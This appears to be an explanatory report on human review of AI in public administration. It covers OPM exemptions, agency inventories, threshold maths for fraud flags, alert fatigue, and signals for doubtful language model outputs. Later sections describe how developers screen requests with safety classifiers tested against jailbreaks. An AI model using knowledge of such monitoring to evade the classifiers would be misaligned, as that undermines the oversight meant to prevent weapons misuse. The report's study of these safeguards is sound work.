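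Starr's argument works if the official actually considers the whole package. But highlighting also affects what people read, and the model may not mark the line that would have qualified an applicant. It's also unclear how much time the exemption saves. Starr's post doesn't show that the minimum practices cause the delays, and an agency tests a tool and assesses its impact mostly once per tool, not once per applicant. OPM reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from using a tool.

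### An exemption that rests on untested behaviour

The exemption depends on what reviewers do, but the minimum practices no longer require an exempt agency to test the tool, monitor it, or train and assess its operators. The agency therefore doesn't have to collect much of the evidence that could show its officials had started approving the tool's outputs without properly reviewing them.

Even when a system is exempt, OPM says that agencies must still verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that each hiring action is documented and auditable, and that applicants found ineligible can ask for reconsideration. OPM will also cover AI in its own oversight of agencies' hiring. Its sample wording for a determination includes a promise to revisit the decision if audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented". This wording is useful, but it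 is optional and does not commit anyone to doing an audit.

Review practices can also change after the determination. An agency might exempt a tool because three officials read every file, then lose two of them and keep the exemption. The Chief AI Officer may reopen the question but, unlike with a waiver, has no duty to recertify the determination each year.

### Two European tests

The EU's AI Act has an exemption of its own. Under Article 6(3), a system used for one of the purposes in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

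- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it does a preparatory task for an assessment.

In the EU, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A model that rates job applicants would very likely count as profiling them, so it would stay high-risk even if an official carefully read all 900 résumés. Software that only sorts attachments into folders might be exempt because its work is preparatory.

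Material influence is also a lower threshold than principal basis, because an output can influence a decision that rests mainly on something else. The provider assesses the system and documents the result before putting it on the market, so the exemption depends mostly on what the system is for. This means the exemption doesn't depend entirely on the reviewer's diligence, but the provider may not know how an office will actually use the product.

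The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a test closer to OPM's. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but would not disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

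The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender made a "decision", SCHUFA would not owe the loan applicant an explanation of the logic, and the lender lacked the information to give one. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling relied on a factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

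A government office that buys scores from a contractor could be in the same position as the lender. The court and OPM both disregarded the formal division of roles. However, the court relied on the pattern of outcomes, while OPM relies heavily on the reasons officials record. An office can copy good reasons into a file more easily than it can fake a pattern of outcomes. The pattern can still mislead, because a careful official who checks an accurate score will also agree with it almost every time.

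### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact, or 12.3%. In 2024, they applied the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels to 351 uses, 16.5% of a smaller total. The share fell partly because NASA newly reported hundreds of research uses, only one of which is high-impact.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained a label for the first time. Nine of the 32 that lost it were Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Agencies dropped the label in more than half of the 32 cases because, they said, the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 2024 labels had covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings,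 so an agency could drop the label without changing the tool or how people used it.

FedScoop found that agencies across the government put 110 AI uses in a new category for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The Department of Homeland Security's January inventory had 46 uses in this category and 51 active high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract information for immigration officers from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE's output is only address data and so not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. But even if an address isn't the basis for an arrest, a wrong one could send officers to a stranger's home.

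Brookings found that agencies also left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the deployed uses that kept the high-impact label. The public can't tell from these omissions whether an agency skipped a test.

A complete entry wouldn't include much about the reviewers either. The inventory form has nine risk management questions, most of them multiple choice, and OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses. The questions cover topics such as testing, operator training, fail-safes and appeals, but not how officials review individual outputs or how often they find mistakes.

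### The deadline of 3 April 2026

When the deadline for the minimum practices passed, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories from before and after the date. The table shows some of the results reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
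| Energy | Removed the label from its two deployed high-impact uses, including Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| NASA | Kept one high-impact use, with monitoring still in progress and the independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
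| Homeland Security | Published no update until July |

VA did the most visible work, although the completed fields show only that VA reports having the safeguards. Energy's change is plausible for a general office assistant, since most of its output plays no part in decisions about anyone's rights. But general-purpose models are difficult to label because the label applies to a use, not to the software. If a manager at Oak Ridge asked Copilot to compare two candidates for promotion, that would be a different use and would fall in a presumed category.

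Hardly any agencies used a waiver. The Department of Energy reported one, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it also listed the tool as not high-impact, and such tools don't need waivers. Agencies may have little use for waivers because they can remove every requirement, with less paperwork, by determining that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision.

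### Updates and audits since April

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory more than three months late. It filled in most of the risk information for its high-impact uses and labelled the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool, high-impact for the first time. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how the department also removed information. Customs and Border Protection took the high-impact label off a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the risk information it had entered earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", where the practices are not mandatory, and deleted its risk information too.

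ICE also retired a real résumé screener, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. ICE had correctly labelled the tool high-impact, a label that should have come with pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and independent review. FedScoop reported that all three were still in progress when ICE began using the tool in January 2026.

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that Homeland Security and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

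The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans, and left the pilot out of its AI inventory. SBA managers told the agency's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Under M-25-21, detecting fraud against government services is presumed high-impact, so the managers would have needed a documented reason for leaving the label off. The inspector general also found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and SBA agreed to develop one.

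## How does the threshold of a risk flag divide work between the system and the reviewer?

A fraud detection tool like the one SBA tried typically gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which an official takes a closer look. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but gives officials more cases to check, most of which turn out to be sound.

### Building a case flag

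In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests that show signs of fraud before it pays the money.

The builder of such a flag first chooses the outcome to predict, in this case a fraudulent request. The department rarely knows for certain who committed fraud, so it counts a flag as correct if an official refused the payment. This means an official's mistaken refusal looks the same in the records as a real fraud.

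The builder then needs data on past cases and their outcomes. DWP uses characteristics of the claim but withholds the list, presumably so that fraudsters can't work around it. The model uses these characteristics to calculate a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. A frontier model could help by extracting facts from scanned letters, but the arithmetic in the rest of this section is the same whatever software produces the score. A language model's answer doesn't come with such a score, so output flags need other signals.

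Requests that score above the threshold go to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the payment. DWP does not tell the official the score or that a model picked the case. This makes it harder for the official to simply follow the model, but it also gives them no hint about where to look, which probably slows the review.

Finally, the office decides what a flag triggers. At DWP, a flagged payment waits for an official's decision. Flagged requests that officials approved took a median of one day longer than requests approved automatically. That delay is short for most purposes, but it matters more to someone who asked for an advance because they couldn't pay a bill. Other flags only prompt a closer look while the payment continues, and some lead straight to a sanction or a debt, a practice that has caused several benefit scandals.

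DWP is testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three measures describe how well a flag works. A "bad" claim here is one the office should refuse or correct, and a "sound" claim is one it should pay.

- Sensitivity = flagged bad claims ÷ all bad claims
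- Specificity = unflagged sound claims ÷ all sound claims
- Precision = flagged bad claims ÷ all flagged claims

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are bad, a base rate of 1%. The table compares two thresholds, assuming each flag takes 15 minutes to review.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Bad claims flagged | 900 | 700 |
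| Sound claims flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Total flags | 5,850 | 1,690 |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |
| Bad claims missed | 100 | 300 |
| Review time | about 1,460 hours | about 420 hours |

At the lower threshold, the tool wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 sound claims, which is 4,950 claims, and correctly flags 900 bad ones. So 85% of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies 95% of sound claims and 90% of bad ones correctly.

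Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the tool:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The lower threshold would have a precision of 67% if 10% of the claims were bad, but under 2% if only 0.1% were. An agency that buys a tool tested on cases full of known fraud can therefore find it far less precise on ordinary claims. This problem is extreme in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

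Overall accuracy, the share of all claims the tool classifies correctly, is not much help here. It is 95% at the lower threshold and nearly 99% at the higher one, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99% and find no bad claims.

Moving from the higher to the lower threshold adds 4,160 flags and finds 200 more bad claims. Finding each extra bad claim therefore takes about 21 reviews, or a little over five hours of work.

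### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Whether those five hours are worth it depends on what each kind of error costs. Let M be the money saved by stopping a bad claim, R the cost of a review, and D the harm that a delay does to a sound claimant. If p is the probability that a claim is bad, the office gains on average by flagging it when

p × M > R + (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > (R + D) ÷ (M + D).

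Suppose stopping a bad claim saves $1,000, a review costs $15 and delaying a good claim does $45 of harm. The office should then flag claims with at least a $60 ÷ $1,045, or about 6%, probability of being bad. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about six in every hundred claims scored at 6% are bad.

With these figures, the higher threshold in the table is better. The lower one would save another $200,000 by catching 200 more bad claims, but the extra reviews would cost $62,400, and delaying 3,960 more sound claimants would do $178,200 of harm. The lower threshold would be better if the office valued the harm of each delay at less than about $35.

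Nobody can look up the true value of D, but an office that leaves it out of the calculation is in effect setting it to zero. D also depends on what the flag triggers. If a flag stopped payments for weeks and did $500 worth of harm, the office should flag a claim only when the probability of a problem was above 34%.

The right threshold also depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, accounts for the loss that remains after human review. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad claims they open, a flag on a bad claim saves an average of $700 instead of $1,000, and the threshold in the example rises from about 6% to 8%. An office therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors to set its threshold properly.

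A single threshold can also affect some groups more harshly than others. DWP's fairness assessment of its model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than those from people aged 35 to 44, yet officials confirmed a smaller share of those flags. People in these groups with valid requests were therefore more likely to face an unnecessary delay. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of unfair treatment, but said it would retrain the model. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes including such disparities in the calculation from the start, alongside missed cases and the number of interventions.

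### When staffing sets the threshold

Many offices don't have enough staff time to review every case flagged at the threshold that the costs would justify. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) proves that once the scores are fixed, the limit on the number of flags alone determines the threshold. An office with 420 hours for reviews can check 1,680 claims at 15 minutes each, so it flags the 1,680 with the highest scores.

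If half the staff leave, the same office can check only 840 claims, so at least 160 of the 1,000 bad claims will get through even if every flag is right. Changing the threshold to fit the smaller staff means accepting more bad claims, though it may look like a technical adjustment to the software. An office that never wrote down why it chose the original threshold may not notice that it has made this choice.

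Worse, the office might keep the lower threshold without enough staff to review the flags. Officials would then have 420 hours for 5,850 flags, or just over four minutes each. If they spent 15 minutes on each flag and took the flags in order of arrival, they would review about 1,690 and find roughly 260 bad claims. They would find 700 bad claims by reviewing the same number at the higher threshold.

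Matching the number of flags to the available staff isn't always best either, because officials ignore some flags and open some unflagged files on a hunch or a tip. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of asking for a service unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. When too many people ask, the service chooses among them at random. With 40 places, it should flag the 60 people with the highest scores, which produces 40 requests on average. With only 10 places, it should flag the top 30, even though this produces about 25 requests. Flagging nobody would produce about 10 requests, enough to fill the places, but would make no use of the scores. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's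 benefit.

Hiring reviewers can do more good than improving the score. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), a study of how to find jobseekers at high risk, concluded that the first priority is often enough capacity to screen 5–10% of people, even if the office picks them at random.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests a procedure for cases in which an office has too few reviewers to keep losses acceptable. The office sets limits on review work and losses in advance, looks for a threshold that meets both on one set of cases, and tests it on another. If no threshold works, the system may not process documents by itself, and the office may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

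### Does human review become nominal as the volume grows?

Hiroki Naito, a researcher at a Japanese instruments company, argues in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) that this mismatch will get steadily worse. Naito reasons that human review becomes a formality because people remain liable for mistakes and can check only so much, while AI keeps increasing the amount of material to check. Even a large improvement in accuracy may not help. If a regulator receives 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them, it makes one such mistake a year. If AI increases the applications to 100,000 and reduces the error rate to 0.01%, the regulator makes ten.

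*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. At the lower threshold in the example, V × L is about 1,460 hours, so an office with 420 hours of reviewer time doesn't meet the condition. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, that growth offsets a doubling of the number of reviewers in 2.6 years.

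Some evidence from patent offices supports the argument. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

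The argument is weaker for a benefits office. Naito limits it to fields in which anyone can submit as much as they like, and excludes, for example, a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis. Benefit claims fall in between. A chatbot can make claims easier to file and longer, but the number of veterans with a given injury is limited. The office can also keep the number of flags constant by raising the threshold. Its reviews can then stay thorough, although they cover a shrinking share of the claims. Raising the threshold doesn't work where the law requires a person to approve every decision.

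Naito's other conditions don't always hold either. The argument applies only if no mechanical check can establish whether an output is correct. An office can automatically check reported earnings against payroll records, but not an opinion on how severe someone's knee pain is. Better tools can also reduce the time per item. Naito says this only postpones the problem, but by the paper's formula, a permanent 95% cut in the workload at 30% annual growth gives an agency 11.4 years, which is a long time to hire people or change its procedures. Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and the simulations use assumed figures rather than measurements from a real office.

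### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also stop taking flags seriously long before they run out of time to review them. This is called alert fatigue, and most of the research on it comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about things like drug allergies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, when people have too much work or spend too much effort separating informative alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, when they see the same alert so often that they stop responding to it.

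Overload and desensitisation can both happen in a claims office, but they need different remedies. More staff would relieve overload, but officials could still stop paying attention to repetitive flags. To reduce desensitisation, the office would have to remove or rewrite flags that officials keep dismissing for the same good reason.

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites an earlier study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and warns that overriding can become a habit that extends to correct alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on patient monitors. Of the 48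 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. In some cases, nurses had turned the alarms off.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are tired or careless, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. At the lower threshold in the example, 85% of the flags are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 85% of them. A reviewer who dismissed nearly everything without reading it would have a similar override rate, so a manager couldn't tell the two apart from that rate alone.

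People are also more likely to miss problems when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets in a visual search when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists and airport security officers, so training doesn't make people immune. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they lose the ability to see it.

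This could cancel out the advantage of a lower threshold. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the bad claims they review when only 15% of the flags are right, and 10% when 41% are right. They would then catch 630 bad claims at either threshold, despite spending 1,040 more hours at the lower one. These miss rates come from experiments with images, so they may not apply to people who read claim files. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, the effect appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Benefit officials rarely find out, so the effect might be weaker for them.

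Some offices could do without a fixed threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. An earlier system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewers abandoned it and looked at whatever seemed important, such as something they had heard about on the news. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. The group replaced the alerts with a ranked list, so reviewers could start with the most unusual data and stop when the items no longer seemed worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with the old approach.

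Only three people reviewed the data, and they decided for themselves when to stop. A benefits office would probably need a firmer rule, because an official who is behind on other work has a reason to decide early that the rest of the list looks fine.

### What an office misses when it reviews only flagged cases

At the higher threshold, the tool misses 300 bad claims. If the office investigates only flagged claims, it will record only the 700 bad claims that the tool flagged, and the sensitivity calculated from its records will be 100%.

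The records then become training data for the next version. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) includes a diagram of DWP's process in which the outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm. Suppose most of the 300 missed claims contain forged letters from employers, which were uncommon in the old data. If the office labels all unflagged claims as sound, it trains the new model to treat forged letters as a sign of a sound claim. If it leaves the unflagged claims out of the training data, the new model gets almost no examples of the trick. In both cases, precision may look excellent because the tool keeps finding the kinds of fraud it found before.

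This distortion is a form of selection bias. In 2007, Pinquet and colleagues proposed a correction for it, using a dataset in which investigators had checked some claims at random (cited in Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025). The simplest way for an office to get such data is to review a random sample of the claims the tool did not flag. Reviewers should not know which claims come from the sample, because they might expect those to be fine and read them less carefully.

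Random checks take a lot of time when bad claims are rare. At the higher threshold, 98,310 claims have no flag and about 0.3% of these are bad. A random sample of 1,000 would take 250 hours to check and turn up about three bad claims. From three, the office could only estimate that it was missing somewhere between 60 and 860 in total, but that would be enough to show whether the tool was missing thousands. Checking 4,000 claims would take 1,000 hours and narrow the range to roughly 150 to 515. A small office can spread the work over a year, or sample more heavily among claims just below the threshold and correct for this when it calculates the total.

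DWP does something similar with Universal Credit advances. It mixes the requests that its model rates as high-risk with a control sample chosen by stratified random sampling, which divides requests into groups and draws at random from each. The same officials review both without knowing which are which. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as the random sampling.

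A factor of three is modest compared with the invented example, where claims flagged at the higher threshold are bad 41 times as often as claims drawn at random. DWP does not publish the precision of its flags, but it estimates that fraud and error made up between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances that year, or at most 7.5%. If the share of bad requests was similar and the control group was typical of all requests, at most 22.5% of the flags (three times 7.5%) would be right, and more than three quarters would be wrong.

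In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official reports that over three years, officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025). Schofield credits DWP's wider controls with indirectly preventing much more fraud.

The control group also doesn't show how much fraud DWP misses. For benefits in general, DWP estimates fraud and error by checking statistical samples from five or six benefits each year, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. But Schofield wrote that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent, and infers the level from its wider statistics. Without that proportion, DWP can't calculate the model's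 sensitivity with any precision.

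## How can doubtful outputs and dangerous requests be flagged in a language model?

A fraud model scores each claim, so the office only has to choose a threshold. A language model returns text in which true and false sentences look alike, so someone has to build a signal that distinguishes them. The agency or its contractor usually builds these output flags, because they have the files to check the text against. The developer builds most flags for dangerous requests, because it worries that someone might use the model to design a weapon or break into a network.

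### Six signals of a doubtful output

Suppose the two-page summary of the knee claim includes the sentence "The veteran first sought treatment for the knee on 14 March 2011." The model invented that date, which appears nowhere in the 600 pages. It also left out the surgeon's note from 2009.

A program can use token probabilities to flag doubtful statements. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a model working from a file writes the date "14 March 2011". If "14" had a probability of only 0.3 and the rest was spread over other days, the file probably didn't settle the day, and the program can flag the sentence. But the probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. A correct sentence can score low if there were several good ways to phrase it, and an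 invented date can score high if many other pages in the file are from March 2011. Some developers don't give customers these probabilities.

A program can ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the rating is generated text, like the answer itself, and is useful only if it is lower when the answer is wrong.

A program can flag doubtful outputs by requesting the same summary five times and comparing the results. Five different dates would suggest that the model is guessing. This check costs five times as much as a single run, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time. If a smudge makes "2017" look like "2011" on a scanned page, all five summaries may well give the wrong year.

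A program can check a summary against its source by splitting the summary into separate claims and looking for a passage that supports each one. A text search can find a date in the usual formats. For a claim like "the knee gives way on stairs", another model has to judge whether a passage means the same thing, and it can get that wrong. Bad scans cause false flags because the search can't find text that is there, and a date that belongs to a different injury passes a simple search. The check also starts from the summary, so it misses anything the summary left out, such as the surgeon's note. An office could instead check whether the summary mentions each page of the file, but this would flag hundreds of pages, because a two-page summary is supposed to leave out nearly all of them.

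**Fixed rules** check the text against facts the office knows must be true, such as that an in-service injury can't predate enlistment. They take little computing power, and an official can see exactly why a rule flagged the text. They only catch problems somebody anticipated.

The office can use a second language model as a judge, giving it the summary and the file and asking which statements are wrong. The judge can detect errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a real date attached to the wrong injury, but it also makes errors of its own.

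If the veteran served from 2006 to 2012, the signals would do roughly this:

| Signal | The invented date | The missing surgeon's note |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Marked, if the model wavered between dates | Missed, since there are no tokens to score |
| Stated confidence | Marked, if the model gives a low rating | Probably missed |
| Repeated runs | Marked, if the runs produce different dates | Marked, if some runs mention the note |
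| Source check | Marked | Missed |
| Rule that the date must fall within service | Missed | Missed |
| Second model | Probably marked, if it has the file | Possibly marked, if it reads the whole file |

The source check is the obvious choice for dates, names and sums because they either appear in the file or don't. For the omission, the office might do best with a different rule, such as requiring every summary to list all surgical records.

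### A test on parliamentary questions

Seemingly trivial details of the set-up can affect how much a signal finds. In *Beyond accuracy*, a November study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, then compared its labels with those of human coders. Yorke used eight versions of the task, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples and whether the model reasoned before answering. All eight scored about the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

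UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers, so Yorke tried a simple way to do that. A program checked one selected token in each output and flagged the output if the model's highest probability for any valid topic code at that token was below 0.99.

In the default version, the rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs and worked reasonably well, since 83.6% of the unflagged labels matched the human coding, compared with 69.6% of all labels. In a version where the model first reasoned step by step, the rule flagged 0.9%, and the unflagged labels were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). Across the eight versions, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

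That means about 126 wrong labels would have bypassed the reviewers in the default version and about 372 in the step-by-step version, however good the reviewers were. One likely reason is that when the model reasons first, the selected token may come before its final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. An office could cause this by accident if someone tried to improve the prompt by asking for reasoning. The flags would nearly stop, and a manager could mistake that for fewer errors.

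No reviewer took part in the study, so the results show which outputs would have been flagged to a reviewer but not how many errors the reviewer would have corrected. Labels also counted as "wrong" if they differed from the human coding, which is sometimes debatable. For example, when an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the human coders and five versions of the task chose "Law and Crime", while the other three versions chose "Social Welfare".

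In the study, repeated runs were also a fairly poor way to find wrong labels. When Yorke ran the default version five times without changing anything, 65 of the 1,200 questions changed label at least once. Around 365 of the default version's labels differed from the human coding, so repetition could have flagged fewer than a fifth of them. Comparing the eight versions worked better. They disagreed on 291 questions, which by my calculation included just under half of the default version's wrong labels. On another 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

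Leaving out the disputed questions raised the default version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An agency should therefore ask which cases a supplier left out when calculating its accuracy figure. Yorke also reviewed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

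### When the judge is another model

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) found something close to the opposite of a common worry about AI judges, which is that they will approve bad work because it comes with an impressive account of how carefully someone checked it.

The researchers gave five models 19 small compliance tasks to judge. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is good on budget, food and service. The judge sees four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews and another model's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. The recommendation either met every criterion or broke exactly one, and the excerpts always included the review that exposed the problem. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how the recommendation was reached. Every judge assessed each recommendation with no account, with four brief steps,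 with a walkthrough of every criterion, and with a more elaborate version that also explicitly claimed to have verified the criterion that the bad recommendation broke.

Across 4,551 judgments, the judges rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But they also rejected good ones, more often as the account became more elaborate. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, the judges wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate one. That rate rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma 3, and from 53% to 75% for MiniMax's M2.5. It rose by 8 and 11 points for two Claude Opus models, too little to distinguish from no effect.

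About 60% of the wrong rejections came with the explanation that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt was about. Labelling the excerpts eliminated that explanation and, with the most elaborate account, cut Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three susceptible models rejected more good work as the account grew, often because they treated work as wrong when no review confirmed some criterion.

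Stated confidence would have done little to filter out the mistakes of Qwen3-Next, the worst judge. Its average stated confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma 3's confidence fell by 15.7 points when it was wrong, so stated confidence may be useful with some models, but an agency would have to test the one it uses.

Suppose two of the forty statements in the knee summary are false. A judge with the study's average error rates would flag both, along with about 15 of the 38 true ones. If the judge were also given an elaborate account of how the first model had checked its work, it would flag about 23 of the true ones, and the official would have to check most of the summary by hand. It would help to label each piece of evidence with its page and the injury it concerns, and to withhold the account from the judge.

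The good detection rate might not carry over to a 600-page file. Chen and colleagues always included the decisive evidence in the seven short excerpts they gave the judge. In a long file, the judge has to find that evidence first. The study doesn't show how well a judge would do that, or whether a confident account would then make it miss more.

### How a developer screens requests

Developers typically flag dangerous requests with a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write rules for what the classifier covers, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They produce training examples from the rules, train the classifier on them, and test whether it still flags dangerous requests. They also test it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass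 safeguards.

The classifier screens the user's request and the model's answer, so it can stop an answer partway through. On Anthropic's Fable models, it also screens everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. An official can therefore trigger a flag with a document someone else wrote, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

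What happens next depends on the developer and the kind of request:

- **Refusal.** The user gets no answer. Anthropic does this when someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning.
- **A weaker model.** A less capable model answers instead, which still helps most honest users but gives an attacker less.
- **Human review.** A person at the developer or the customer reads the flagged exchange and decides whether it was misuse.
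- **Action against the account.** The developer restricts or closes it. OpenAI lets customers appeal such decisions.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier separates conversations that might help someone build a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

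NNSA and Anthropic could not share everything they knew, because NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, generated test prompts, and sent NNSA the results to confirm.

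In that test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3% or more could still make no errors on 80 prompts. At that rate, nearly all flags in ordinary traffic would be false, because hardly anyone is trying to build a nuclear weapon.

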